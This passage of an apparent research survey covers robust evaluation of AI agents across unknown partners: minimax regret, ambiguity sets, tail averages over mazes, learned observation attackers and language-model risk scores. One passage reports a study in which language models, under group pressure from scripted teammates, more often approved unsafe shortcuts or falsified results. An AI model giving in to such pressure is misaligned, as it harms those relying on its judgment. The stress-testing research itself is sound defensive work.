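The first experiment used a five-round game in which each player chooses H, T or S. Choosing H or T lets the players cooperate, while S, for sabotage, costs the team a point and ends the game. A situation is the full history of moves so far, so there is 1 situation in the first round, 4 in the second, then 16, 64 and 256, making 341 in total. That is few enough to check what a teammate would do in each.

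Teammates trained on regret from the start of the game almost always chose S in over a third of the situations, while ROTATE's teammates almost never chose it in any situation. Adding the start-of-game competence reward only partly reduced sabotage, with an average probability of 0.21 even at $\lambda=5$. With the mid-game version of the reward, that probability fell to zero at $\lambda_1=3$ and $\lambda_2=0$.

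The kitchen tasks provide weaker evidence for the mid-game version. *ROTATE* also trained agents with regret and competence measured from the start of the game instead. On four of the six benchmark tasks, these agents performed more like ROTATE's than agents trained on start-of-game regret alone did. This simpler condition was apparently enough to prevent much of the sabotage in those tasks.

### Six cooperative tasks

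The benchmark consisted of five Overcooked kitchens and Level-Based Foraging, in which two players must both stand next to an apple to collect it. For each task, the researchers built 9 to 13 test teammates, some by self-play, some by a method that seeks teammates with different best responses, and some by hand. Each agent played 64 episodes with each teammate.

One of ROTATE's six rivals was *minimax return*, which also generates new teammates but trains them to lower the agent's score. These are the results for both methods and for the best of the other five on each measure. The averages are percentages of food collected for foraging and points for the kitchens. The worst ratio is the lowest share of a best response's score that the agent reached with any test teammate:

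| Task | Average: ROTATE | Average: minimax return | Average: best other | Worst ratio: ROTATE | Worst ratio: minimax return | Worst ratio: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 89.5 | 19.0 | 85.8 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 107.9 | 145.2 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 258.6 | 186.2 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 64.6 | 75.3 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
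| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 77.9 | 111.6 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 36.3 | 103.5 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.43 |

ROTATE came first on both measures in five tasks, and minimax return came first on both in the sixth, so choosing between these two rules wouldn't have changed the winner in any task. ROTATE also had the highest average in the same five tasks when scores were divided by the best response's, as in BR-Prox. A ratio of 0.34 means that the agent lost 66 per cent of the achievable score, so choosing the highest worst ratio minimises the largest percentage regret, which is not quite the maximin rule.

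Minimax return did well in Asymmetric Advantages because each player can make soup alone. The hostile teammate couldn't reduce the score to zero, so the agent learned to work independently. In Forced Coordination, one player must pass ingredients to the other, and in foraging nobody can collect an apple alone. If the teammate refuses to help in either task, the agent has nothing to learn from, and minimax return performed worst of all the methods in both.

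Training on the worst score did better than training on regret in the shared-cooking experiment, but Villin and colleagues only reweighted ten partners that had already learned to cook. Generating partners by minimax return can produce one that never helps, so someone who wants to train on low scores has to control which partners can enter the set.

The effect of the competence weights also varied by task. Raising them generally raised the agent's score with its training teammates, because those teammates became more helpful. With the test teammates, high weights were best in foraging, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, but intermediate weights were best in the other three tasks. Choosing the weights by training score would therefore tend to produce training teammates that were too easy to work with in those three tasks.

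Even so, ROTATE's lead may depend on the benchmark. When its agents played with programs that imitate human players, they had the highest average score in only two of the five kitchens, although no rival did significantly better in the other three. Their average never fell below 61% of the score that two copies of the imitator reach together, while each strong rival did much worse in at least one kitchen. *JaxAHT* (2026) later compared ROTATE with other methods, controlling how much computation each got, and found that no method was consistently best.

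*JaxAHT* also found that training a specialist from scratch often underestimates the best response's score, the same error that Villin and colleagues suspected in their regret training. In Asymmetric Advantages, ROTATE's estimated regret during training stayed below zero after the eighth round, which is impossible for true regret. A separate check on five Counter Circuit teammates compared ROTATE's best responses with specialists trained for twice as long. The specialists scored only 0.9 points higher on average, but the individual differences ranged from 29 points lower to 23 points higher. Errors like these may cancel in an average, but one bad estimate can decide which partner gives the largest regret.

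### The good-faith assumption

*ROTATE* assumes that an agent's teammates will be competent and not hostile. It argues that teammates with whom every well-meaning agent does badly are unlikely to turn up in cooperative work, and that they make learning harder. This makes sense for warehouse robots that share a task, but these are poor reasons for leaving fraudsters out of a test of a public product.

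In the three-agent table, no candidate scores more than 40 with the exploiter. If competence is judged by those scores, a threshold of 50 excludes the exploiter, and agent A then wins by every rule. The release decision would depend on the threshold, even if the developer reported a worst-case result.

The condition can also discourage partners that are difficult but not malicious. A real robot may have a safety stop, and a customer may end a conversation for good after one insult. Once either happens, nobody can recover, so training for mid-game competence steers the generator away from such partners. An agent that never meets them may not learn to keep its distance or to be polite.

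The test teammates were filtered in a similar way. The researchers tuned one group to be "not too adversarial", which ruled out teammates that did well with their own partners but scored close to zero with everyone else's. This filter would exclude both saboteurs and a well-meaning cook with one rigid habit, since the scores alone don't distinguish the two. The benchmark results are therefore evidence about coordination with fairly accommodating teammates.

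*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) filters the tasks instead of the partners. It tests 19 language models on 240 tasks in which a scripted teammate creates a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or falsifying a result. A task counts towards a model's score only if the model can solve it alone when given all the facts. This removes most failures caused by lack of ability but keeps the difficult teammate in the test.

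Every model passed most tasks when the scripted teammate behaved well, but scores fell by 20.2 to 46.6 points when it caused trouble. A test with only well-behaved teammates would have missed this drop. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93 per cent of the tests for resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct. However, success with one bad teammate didn't guarantee success with several, because group pressure in larger teams led to more unsafe approvals.

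Regret can work with hostile partners if the score rewards the right response to them. Suppose a fraudster asks a payment agent for a transfer, and the agent scores 100 for refusing and 0 for paying. The best response scores 100, so the fraudster passes the competence condition, and an agent that pays has a regret of 100. If the score counts only completed transfers that benefit both sides, the best response scores 0. The fraudster then fails the condition, and an agent that pays has a regret of 0.

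### When several agents tie on the largest regret

Even with a suitable partner set, minimax regret can fail to identify a single best agent, because it ranks agents with the same largest regret as equally good, however much they differ with other partners. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* illustrates this with a game of 64 levers. The correct lever scores 1 and any other scores −1. In some levels the agent can see which lever is correct. In the others it can't, and scores are multiplied by ten.

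When the answer is hidden, the agent can only guess. It averages about −9.7 against a benchmark of 10, so its regret is about 19.7, which training cannot reduce. When the answer is visible, regret is at most 2. An agent that always pulls the correct lever when the answer is visible therefore has the same maximum regret as one that ignores the answer. In the experiment, regret-based training concentrated on the hidden levels and produced an agent that did badly even when the answer was visible.

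The proposed refinement applies the minimax-regret rule repeatedly. It first finds a policy that minimises the largest regret and fixes the policy's behaviour in every history that can arise in the highest-regret levels. It then minimises the largest regret over the remaining levels without changing that behaviour, and repeats this until it has covered every level. Each step preserves the original bound on regret and never raises the largest regret among the remaining levels. In the lever game, the resulting agent still guessed when it had to, but chose correctly whenever the answer was visible.

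These experiments were designed to produce unavoidable regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* notes that stagnation was not a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could often do well on every level. Unavoidable regret seems more likely with unfamiliar partners, since an agent often must act before it can tell who its partner is.

The refinement would also be harder to apply to partners, because it requires knowing which histories each level can produce, and a developer rarely knows which histories a person can produce. If a fraudster and an honest customer open a conversation the same way, the refinement can't change the agent's response to that opening once it has been fixed for the fraudster. It can improve the agent's behaviour only after the honest customer does something the fraudster never would.

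## Adversarial team games: guarding against a range of partner distributions

A developer rarely knows exactly how common each kind of partner will be, but usually has some information. For example, they may know from an earlier product's logs that exploiters are a minority. They can use this information to define an ambiguity set, a set of plausible partner distributions, and judge each agent by its lowest expected score or highest expected regret within that set. This way, they don't have to trust one exact distribution or guard against all of them.

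### Γ-minimax

Statisticians call this approach *Γ-minimax*, where Γ (capital gamma) is the ambiguity set. The version for scores and the version for regret are

$$\max_\pi\min_{\beta\in\Gamma}U(\pi,\beta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_\pi\max_{\beta\in\Gamma}\sum_\sigma\beta(\sigma)R(\pi,\sigma).$$

*Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) traces the idea to the statistician Herbert Robbins in 1951. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022) relates it to a 1989 model by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in which a person holds several probability distributions at once. If Γ contains a single distribution, both versions choose the agent with the highest expected score. If it contains every distribution, they become maximin and minimax regret, as *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) sets out.

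In the three-agent table, let the exploiter's probability $p$ lie between 0.05 and 0.30, with the other two partners equally likely. *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (2020) covers sets of this form, where the developer only has to put bounds on a probability. Expected scores are again lowest at the upper limit, where A averages 69.5, C 60 and B 47. The expected regrets are

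$$A:\ 30p,\qquad B:\ 45-45p,\qquad C:\ 20-5p.$$

A's regret is largest at the upper limit, where it is 9. The regrets of B and C are largest at the lower limit, where they are 42.75 and 19.75, and they stay there however far the upper limit rises. Both versions therefore choose A. With higher upper limits they begin to disagree:

| Upper limit for $p$ | Worst expected score: A | B | C | Choice by score | A's largest expected regret | Choice by regret |
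|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 69.5 | 47 | 60 | A | 9 | A |
| 0.50 | 52.5 | 45 | 50 | A | 15 | A |
| 0.60 | 44 | 44 | 45 | C | 18 | A |
| 0.64 | 40.6 | 43.6 | 43 | B | 19.2 | A |
| 0.80 | 27 | 42 | 35 | B | 24 | C |
| 1.00 | 10 | 40 | 25 | B | 30 | C |

The choice by score is A until the limit passes $4/7$, then C until it passes 0.625, and then B. The choice by regret is A until the limit passes 0.658, and C at all higher limits. When the limit is 0.64, the developer would therefore choose the most guarded agent by one criterion and the most trusting by the other. If the developer can assign agents at random, the choice by regret changes at $4/7$ instead, to the mixture of one part A and six parts C.

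The exact limits of the range often don't matter. Both versions select A for any range that stays below $4/7$, because A has the highest expected score throughout it. A developer can first calculate where the ranking changes, then ask whether the true distribution could plausibly lie beyond that point.

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) points out, though, that when an agent receives evidence about its partner, the best plan made in advance need not match the best choice once the evidence arrives. Suppose an agent reads its partner's first message and then behaves like A, B or C. Exploiters send a suspicious message nine times in ten, and other partners one time in ten. With $p$ between 0.05 and 0.30, the plan with the smallest maximum regret is to behave like A after an ordinary message and like B after a suspicious one. But after a suspicious message, $p$ lies between 0.32 and 0.79,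 and minimising the maximum regret over that range selects C. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) treats minimising maximum regret in advance and minimising it after seeing the data as separate criteria, which agree if the set contains only one distribution.

So the developer has to decide whether to fix the whole policy before release or let the agent reapply the rule in each conversation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple agent that maximises its worst-case expected score as it learns. Its updating method is designed to avoid conflicts between the two approaches.

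### Capture the flag with a hidden flag

*Beyond Bayesian Nash* applies ambiguity sets to a game between two teams. Three Blue agents have 16 moves to capture a flag that two Red agents defend. The flag is at the end of the Left, Right or Middle corridor. Red knows which corridor, but Blue finds out only when it gets close. Blue scores 1 for a capture and −1 for running out of time, so an average score 0.2 higher means a capture rate ten percentage points higher. Each combination of flag location and Red defence corresponds to one partner, and all the partners are hostile.

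Blue's forecast gives Left a probability of 0.10, Right 0.35 and Middle 0.55. The ambiguity set requires only that Left stay at or below 0.15. Right and Middle can divide the rest in any way, so the set includes distributions far from the forecast, such as one in which the flag is always on the right. This assumes that a rare location will stay rare, perhaps because the terrain makes it unsuitable, while Red may switch freely between the common ones.

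The main experiment compares four policies for Blue:

- The *nominal* policy has the highest expected score under the forecast. The corresponding solution of the game is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.
- The *full-regret* policy has the smallest maximum regret over all three locations.
- The *limited-regret* policy has the smallest maximum expected regret within the ambiguity set. This is the new proposal.
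- The *limited-maximin* policy has the highest worst expected score within the same set. It is a form of distributionally robust optimisation.

In each equilibrium, Red sees the flag's location and plays its best response to Blue. A smaller game with three hidden types and five actions for Blue shows how the policies differ. The forecast gives the third type a probability of 0.05, and the ambiguity set caps it at 0.15. The full-regret policy plays an action that works well only against this rare type 39 per cent of the time, while the limited-regret policy never plays it. Across the distributions in the set, the limited-regret policy has a lower worst expected score than limited maximin (0.435 compared with 0.627) but a higher average (0.735 compared with 0.696).

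### The 24-block experiment

In capture the flag, the researchers trained each kind of Blue policy separately against each of three fixed Red strategies, rather than computing full equilibria. They took the Red strategies from equilibria among simple scripted strategies. They repeated these 12 training runs in 24 blocks, and all the runs in a block started from the same neural network and random seed.

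The table shows the limited-regret policy's result minus the other policy's, with 95 per cent intervals. The limited-regret policy did better where the number is negative in the regret column or positive in the other two. Regret is relative to the best policy found for each location in the same block, and the mean score averages over the distributions in the ambiguity set.

| Red's strategy from | Compared with | Worst-case regret | Worst-case score | Mean score |
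|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal equilibrium | Nominal | −0.183 (−0.325 to −0.039) | 0.214 (0.066 to 0.356) | 0.001 (−0.076 to 0.078) |
| | Full regret | −0.628 (−0.701 to −0.552) | 0.660 (0.584 to 0.732) | 0.349 (0.296 to 0.403) |
| | Limited maximin | 0.013 (−0.033 to 0.057) | −0.030 (−0.069 to 0.008) | 0.041 (−0.001 to 0.084) |
| Full-regret equilibrium | Nominal | −0.146 (−0.288 to −0.005) | 0.164 (0.019 to 0.307) | −0.006 (−0.080 to 0.071) |
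| | Full regret | −0.039 (−0.093 to 0.013) | 0.039 (−0.018 to 0.100) | 0.029 (−0.014 to 0.075) |
| | Limited maximin | 0.033 (−0.012 to 0.078) | −0.048 (−0.092 to −0.006) | 0.028 (−0.007 to 0.061) |
| Limited-regret equilibrium | Nominal | −0.155 (−0.276 to −0.038) | 0.196 (0.079 to 0.316) | 0.009 (−0.055 to 0.075) |
| | Full regret | −0.059 (−0.114 to −0.004) | 0.066 (0.007 to 0.126) | 0.056 (0.013 to 0.101) |
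| | Limited maximin | 0.005 (−0.036 to 0.046) | −0.008 (−0.049 to 0.034) | 0.051 (0.013 to 0.090) |

The clearest result is that, under its worst distribution in the set, the limited-regret policy captured the flag 8 to 11 percentage points more often than the nominal policy against all three Red strategies. The mean didn't detectably change, but it covers the whole set, so it doesn't measure how much performance the policy gives up for the extra protection if the forecast is right.

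The advantage over full regret is very large against the first Red strategy, uncertain against the second and small against the third. In one block that *Beyond Bayesian Nash* describes in detail, the full-regret policy trained mostly against the rare Left flag and did badly when the flag was elsewhere. All runs started from a copy of one scripted policy, and a different starting policy might change this comparison.

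The comparison with limited maximin is inconclusive. All three intervals for worst-case regret include zero, but they are also consistent with modest differences in either direction. Limited maximin had a higher worst-case score against one Red strategy, and limited regret had a higher mean against another. With nine intervals, one of these differences could plausibly be due to chance.

One likely reason is that both methods trained on similar distributions. In the block described in detail, regret training first moved to 15 per cent Left and 85 per cent Right, and maximin training to Right alone. The researchers therefore designed a second map, with the Middle flag harder to reach and the Right flag easier. No agent does well when the flag is in the middle, so scores there are low but regret is small. Missing a capture on the right causes large regret. On this map, against the nominal Red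 strategy, limited regret's worst-case regret was 0.065 (0.013 to 0.115) lower than limited maximin's, and its mean was 0.026 (0.003 to 0.049) higher. Its worst-case score was 0.044 (0.023 to 0.067) lower. The two rules can therefore lead to different trained agents, but this result does not show how often they do, because the researchers built the map to separate them.

### When minimising regret gives less protection

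*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) shows that using minimax regret as a precaution can be less safe than trusting the forecast. In its example, a planner places a hub to serve customers whose locations are uncertain, and the cost is the average squared distance to a customer. The hub that minimises the largest regret has a higher cost than the forecast-based hub if the forecast is right, and also a higher worst-case cost, however wrong the planner allows the forecast to be.

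The same thing can happen in the three-agent table. Suppose the developer of a payment agent forecasts $p=0.6$ but considers anything from 0.05 to 0.64 possible. C has the highest average score at the forecast, but minimax regret selects A because C would have a large regret if exploiters turned out to be rare. A averages 44 at the forecast, against 45 for C, and 40.6 at the upper limit, against 43. A developer who chose A to guard against exploiters would therefore have less protection than one who relied on the forecast and chose C.

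Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. A scores 1 point lower at the forecast and 2.4 lower in the worst case, but 18 higher if $p$ is 0.05. That may be acceptable if low scores mean inconvenience, but not if they mean stolen money. Using regret also doesn't always reduce protection against the worst case. In capture the flag, the limited-regret policy had a better worst-case score than the nominal policy in every comparison, and on the second map the difference was 0.336 (0.166 to 0.526).

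Kurtz and van Parys propose replacing regret with *adversarial regret*. They start with the forecast alone and widen the range around it step by step. At each size $\gamma$, they compare the agent's worst expected score with the best worst-case score that anyone could guarantee over that range. Written for scores, the gap is

$$G(\pi,\gamma)=\max_{\pi'}\min_{\beta\in\Gamma_\gamma}U(\pi',\beta)-\min_{\beta\in\Gamma_\gamma}U(\pi,\beta).$$

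The simplest version of their rule chooses the agent whose largest gap over all the range sizes is smallest. In the payment example, the upper limit moves from 0.60 to 0.64 as the range widens. A's largest gap is 3 points, B's is 1 and C's is 0.6, so the rule chooses C. Good results with a favourable partner distribution no longer make up for poor protection. The rule can also allow a larger gap as the forecast error grows. The chosen agent's gap may still be large, but no other choice has a smaller maximum.

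They tested the method on choosing among 50 items with uncertain costs. When costs were normally distributed, it balanced average and worst-case cost better than the alternatives. Ordinary regret either matched the forecast-based choice or did much worse, but this is a weak test of regret because they could only approximate it from sampled costs. When a few costs were extremely high, some settings of the method had higher worst-case costs than most alternatives.

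### Justifying the range

Logs can supply a range if they are a fair sample of future partners. If reviewers find 15 exploiters in 100 randomly chosen conversations, the usual 95 per cent interval for the exploiters' share runs from about 9 to 24 per cent. With 150 in 1,000, it narrows to about 13 to 17 per cent. But Kurtz and van Parys note that if some of the records are corrupt, part of the error margin depends on the corrupt fraction and remains however large the sample is. Fraudsters have a reason to make their conversations look ordinary, and if they succeed, reviewers will count too few of them.

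Expert judgment is more useful for bounds than for exact probabilities. *Γ-Minimax*, a tutorial on the method, argues that because people can seldom state an exact distribution, a statistician should elicit a family of them. A fraud specialist may not know whether $p$ is 0.10 or 0.20 but still be confident that identity checks keep it below one half. In the three-agent example, that bound is enough to choose A. The specialist should give a reason for the bound, such as the identity checks, so the developer can notice if the reason no longer holds.

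A developer who has made similar forecasts before can also use the errors in those forecasts. Kurtz and van Parys mainly study machine-learning forecasts that are usually accurate but have no useful guaranteed limit on their error. They consider ranges from the typical error up to the worst case. In their experiments, they set the outer limit to include 99 per cent of the past data, so that one extreme record would not determine it. Leaving out the most extreme one per cent needs more care when the data describe partners, because an extreme record may be the first sign of an organised attack.

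The worst-case guarantee holds only if the true distribution lies within the range. In the item-choosing experiment, the ranges that led to the best decisions contained none of the test cases, so the guarantee did not apply to any of those cases. A range can therefore work well as a training setting even when there is little reason to believe that it contains the true distribution.

The loss outside the range can be large. With an upper limit of 0.30 on $p$, a developer can report that A averages at least 69.5. But if $p$ is really 0.9, A averages 18.5 and B would have averaged 41. In the smaller game from *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, the limited-regret policy scores −0.33 if the supposedly rare type always appears, while the full-regret policy scores 0.46. Opponents who can influence the distribution have a reason to bring about the cases that the developer assumed were rare. If the scores with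 each partner are already available, the developer can at least report expected scores at several points beyond the limit without running new tests, though this doesn't help with a kind of partner that nobody tested.

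## Maze levels and learned attackers: averaging the worst few per cent

A tester with a good estimate of the partner distribution may still worry about the partners an agent serves worst. One very rare partner can determine the worst-case score yet barely affect the expected score. The percentile score and the tail average are compromises between the two, but they can rank agents in opposite orders, and both are easy to measure incorrectly.

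### What a percentile leaves out

In the three-agent table, let the ordinary and error-prone partners have weights of 0.45 each and the exploiter 0.10. Agent A scores 100, 90 and 10 with them. Only a tenth of partners give it less than 90, so its 20th-percentile score is 90. The worst 20 per cent of partners are the exploiters and an equal share of error-prone partners, so the tail average is

$$\frac{0.10\times 10+0.10\times 90}{0.20}=50.$$

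However badly A does with the exploiter, its 20th percentile stays at 90.

| Agent | 15th or 20th percentile | Average over worst 20% | Average over worst 15% | Average over worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 36.7 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 43.3 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 47.5 | 40 | 25 |

At 15 per cent, the percentile ranks A first and B last, and the tail average reverses that order. Under the tail average, B leads for any share below 17.5 per cent, all three agents tie at 17.5 per cent, and A leads above that.

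The tail average is also the lowest expected score over a particular ambiguity set:

$$T_\alpha(\pi)=\min_{\beta'}U(\pi,\beta')\quad\text{where}\quad \beta'(\sigma)\le\frac{\beta(\sigma)}{\alpha}\ \text{for every partner}.$$

With a tail share of 20 per cent, each partner may be up to five times as common as the tester assumed. The exploiter's weight can then rise to 0.5, which gives A's average of 50 again. By picking a tail share, the tester therefore also decides how far to distrust the weights. A partner assigned zero weight keeps zero weight, however small the share.

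Published tail averages can be misread because researchers label them in opposite ways. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses 0.9 for the worst tenth of outcomes and notes that other work uses 0.1 for the same tail.

### Ten thousand mazes

After PAIRED, researchers developed many rival ways of choosing practice levels, and they usually compared them on a few hand-designed mazes. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, objected that such mazes are arbitrary and don't test whether an agent can cope with its worst solvable levels. Their own test has four steps:

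1. Generate 10,000 random levels in which the agent can reach the goal.
2. Run the trained agent ten times on each level.
3. Select the chosen share of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the agent again on those levels, and report the average success rate of the new runs.

The new runs are needed because the selected levels are partly the unlucky ones. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, give an example with 2,000 levels and four runs on each. Suppose the agent has a 50 per cent chance of success on every level. By luck alone, it will fail all four runs on about 125 levels and succeed just once on about 500. The apparent worst quarter then contains 125 levels with no successes and 375 with one, so the measured success rate is

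$$\frac{125\times 0+375\times 0.25}{500}\approx 0.19.$$

New runs on the same levels would average about 0.5, because the bad luck does not repeat.

This bias can reverse a ranking. A second agent might always fail with one partner in five and always succeed with the rest. Its results don't depend on luck, so its average over the worst quarter is 0.20 whether the tester reuses the selection runs or does new ones. The first agent averages 0.19 on the selection runs and 0.50 on new runs, so it ranks below the second agent only when the tester reuses the selection runs.

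Ten runs per level reduce the bias but don't remove it, especially when the tail is small. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time on each of 10,000 levels would appear to succeed about 58 per cent of the time on its worst 1 per cent of levels.

New runs also leave an error in the other direction. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 50 per cent on a hundred of the levels and 90 per cent on the other 9,900. With ten runs per level, about a third of the selected levels would be easier ones where the agent was unlucky, so the new runs would average about 64 per cent instead of 50. In a safety test this error is worse than the original bias because it makes the agent look safer than it is. More runs per level would reduce both errors.

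Gilewicz and colleagues run each level in two batches. They use one batch to rank the levels and the other to score them, then swap the batches' roles so that both contribute to the score.

### How the choice of levels changed the ranking

Rutherford and colleagues used their test to compare several training methods, including their own, Sampling for Learnability (SFL). SFL trains the agent on levels that it solves only some of the time. It gives each level a priority of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on that level, so priority is highest when $p$ is one half. They developed SFL after finding that common estimates of regret tracked the success rate instead of true regret. One regret-based method had filled its store of practice levels with mazes that the agent already solved 97 per cent of the time.

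In a robot-navigation task, all the methods had similar average success over the 10,000 levels, so a developer looking only at the average would have had little reason to choose SFL. But SFL did better when only the worst levels were counted, over a wide range of cutoffs for which levels were the worst. In Minigrid, a standard set of grid mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed mazes, but SFL was clearly ahead on the worst of the random ones.

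That advantage depended on which levels were in the test. When Rutherford and colleagues halved the maximum number of obstacles, the methods performed almost identically in Minigrid, even on their worst levels, although SFL kept its lead in robot navigation. SFL has also lost its lead on the harder Minigrid levels. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) applied the same test to a method that shifts training weight towards difficult levels, much as Villin and colleagues did with partners. When the method used exact regret, which researchers can calculate in Minigrid, it did far better on the worst levels than any other method tested.

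The tail average doesn't always lead to a different choice of method. Gilewicz and colleagues compared 14 training methods on five simulated four-legged robots walking over uneven ground. For each robot, they grouped the best method with all those not significantly worse. On four of the five robots, averaging over the worst quarter of levels instead of all levels added no new method to this group. Changing the terrain mattered more. On three robots, the method with the highest average on random terrain was not the best on stairs, trenches and other structured terrain not used in training.

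The levels stand in for partners here. The arithmetic of selection applies to any list of measured scores, but SFL's success may not carry over to partners, since mazes, unlike partners, don't react to the agent. Two steps of the test are also harder with partners. A program can check whether a maze has a path to the goal, but there is no such check for whether anyone could have succeeded with a difficult customer. A tester can also reset a maze or a simulated partner before the new runs, but not a person, who after meeting the agent ten times will have learned from it or tired of it.

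### 432 attackers for each agent

Attackers are closer to hostile partners than mazes are. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tested agents that make simulated bodies walk, hop or run. An attacker slightly distorts what the agent senses, within a fixed limit, and learns which distortions lower the agent's score the most.

An attacker's strength depends on its training settings. For one type of attack, Andam and colleagues trained 432 attackers against each of six defended agents, covering every combination of six learning rates for the attacker's policy, six for the network that evaluates its progress, and a few options for three other settings. The strongest 5 per cent of settings, about 22 for each agent, overlapped little between agents. A tester who tunes an attacker against one agent and reuses its settings against a rival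 may therefore make the rival look safer than it is.

The measured minimum also depends on the number of attackers, because adding attackers can lower it but never raise it. Minimums from tests with different numbers of attackers therefore aren't comparable. With another type of attack, no random sample of 7 to 56 settings produced a stronger attacker than the full grid, though larger samples came closer.

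Andam and colleagues sorted the 432 scores for each of five agents from lowest to highest. The agent with the best mean and median failed catastrophically against some attackers, while another agent had no such failures. The minimum score would also show that the first agent can fail, but the sorted scores show how many attackers make it fail.

Tail averages can also rank defences differently from the minimum score. On a simulated two-legged walker, the study's own defence, Advis, had a minimum score of 2,155, compared with 401 for a rival, SA-Reg. Advis also led on averages over shares up to the worst 2 per cent of attackers, but SA-Reg led for larger shares, up to the study's limit of 10 per cent. SA-Reg also scored higher without any attack, with 6,129 against 4,627. Under the strongest attacks, scores varied greatly between episodes, with standard deviations of 1,463 for Advis and 2,097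 for SA-Reg. On two other bodies, Advis led at every share from 1 to 10 per cent.

These scores probably make the agents look safer than they are. Andam and colleagues summarise each attack's 1,000 episodes by the interquartile mean, which drops the worst quarter before they take any minimum or tail average. They also chose each defence's settings using its results against the full set of attackers, then reported results against the same set. This selection bias raises the scores because it favours agents that got lucky, whereas picking the unluckiest partners lowers them.

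Another weakness of the tail averages is that their weights come from the grid of settings. If the researchers had added 432 badly tuned attackers that never harmed the agent, the worst 5 per cent would have grown from about 22 attackers to about 43. The tail average would have risen although the agent was no safer, and the minimum would have stayed the same. A real attacker can also try many settings and keep the best one, so the proportion of settings that succeed doesn't show how often an agent will face a successful attack. Against opponents who can search like this, the minimum is more relevant, provided the tester has searched at least as hard as they would.

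### SHARP: the worst answers of eleven language models

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 language models. Three other models, or in some cases the same ones, judged each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. This gave four harm ratings $h_i$ between 0 and 1, which the study combined into a risk score:

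$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^4\log(1-h_i).$$

Here a higher number is worse, so the tail average is the mean of the highest 5 per cent, or about 45 prompts.

| Model | Mean risk (95% interval) | Average of worst 5% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 (0.387 to 0.516) | 3.782 (3.301 to 4.247) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 (0.402 to 0.524) | 3.499 (3.152 to 3.831) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a lower mean risk than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a higher tail risk. Abhishek and colleagues suggest excluding any model whose tail risk exceeds a set limit. A limit of 3.6 would exclude Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the models' intervals overlap on both measures, so the order might change with another set of similar prompts.

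This is also the only pair that changes places, as the other nine models have the same rank on both measures. In Abhishek and colleagues' table, wherever two models' tail risks differ at least twofold, their mean risks differ by a factor of at least 2.8. The table therefore doesn't support their claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. The measures may agree so well partly because the logarithm makes the mean sensitive to severe answers too. A rating of 0.99 adds more than six times as much risk as a rating of 0.5.

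The size of the tail made little difference either. Changing it from 5 per cent to 10 or to 2.5 per cent swapped only one neighbouring pair of models in the ranking each time. But all these results depend on the prompts, which were mostly in English and centred on Western settings. Differences between prompts explained 26 per cent of the variation in risk, while differences between models explained only 14 per cent. Prompts are also limited stand-ins for partners, because each is a single message that cannot react to the answer.

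### The worst five per cent of what?

SHARP used one answer per prompt, so its worst 5 per cent are individual answers, which could be bad because the prompt was hard for the model or because the model happened to answer it badly. The maze test instead averages repeated runs on each level and then selects the worst levels. When scoring an agent across partners, averaging by partner first can hide rare failures. Suppose an agent reveals private data in one conversation in a hundred, whoever it is talking to. Every partner then has the same average score, so the average over the worst 5 per cent of partners equals the overall mean, whereas an average over the worst 5 per cent of conversations would show the leaks.

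*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) averages the worst share of the answers the model might give to each prompt, then averages over prompts. Applied to partners, this method would also detect the leaks, but it could hide a small group of people whom the agent always serves badly, because the last step is an ordinary average. A developer who reports a "worst 5 per cent" should say whether it refers to partners, to conversations, or to conversations with each partner.

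### Choosing the share and the weights

There is no accepted rule for choosing the size of the tail. Andam and colleagues recommend a small tail where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one where ordinary performance also matters. Liu, Wu and colleagues doubt that one tail size suits all applications and users, and they train a single model that takes the size as an input, so that users can change it later. Training on a small tail may also improve other measures. In the robot-navigation study that labels the worst tenth 0.9, concentrating on smaller tails improved both safety and the overall success rate.

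Whoever makes a release decision should choose the share to average before seeing the scores. Otherwise a developer can choose the share that favours their preferred method, since SA-Reg does better on the worst 5 per cent and Advis does better on the worst 1 per cent. Andam and colleagues report the tail average at many shares, which at least shows where the ranking changes.

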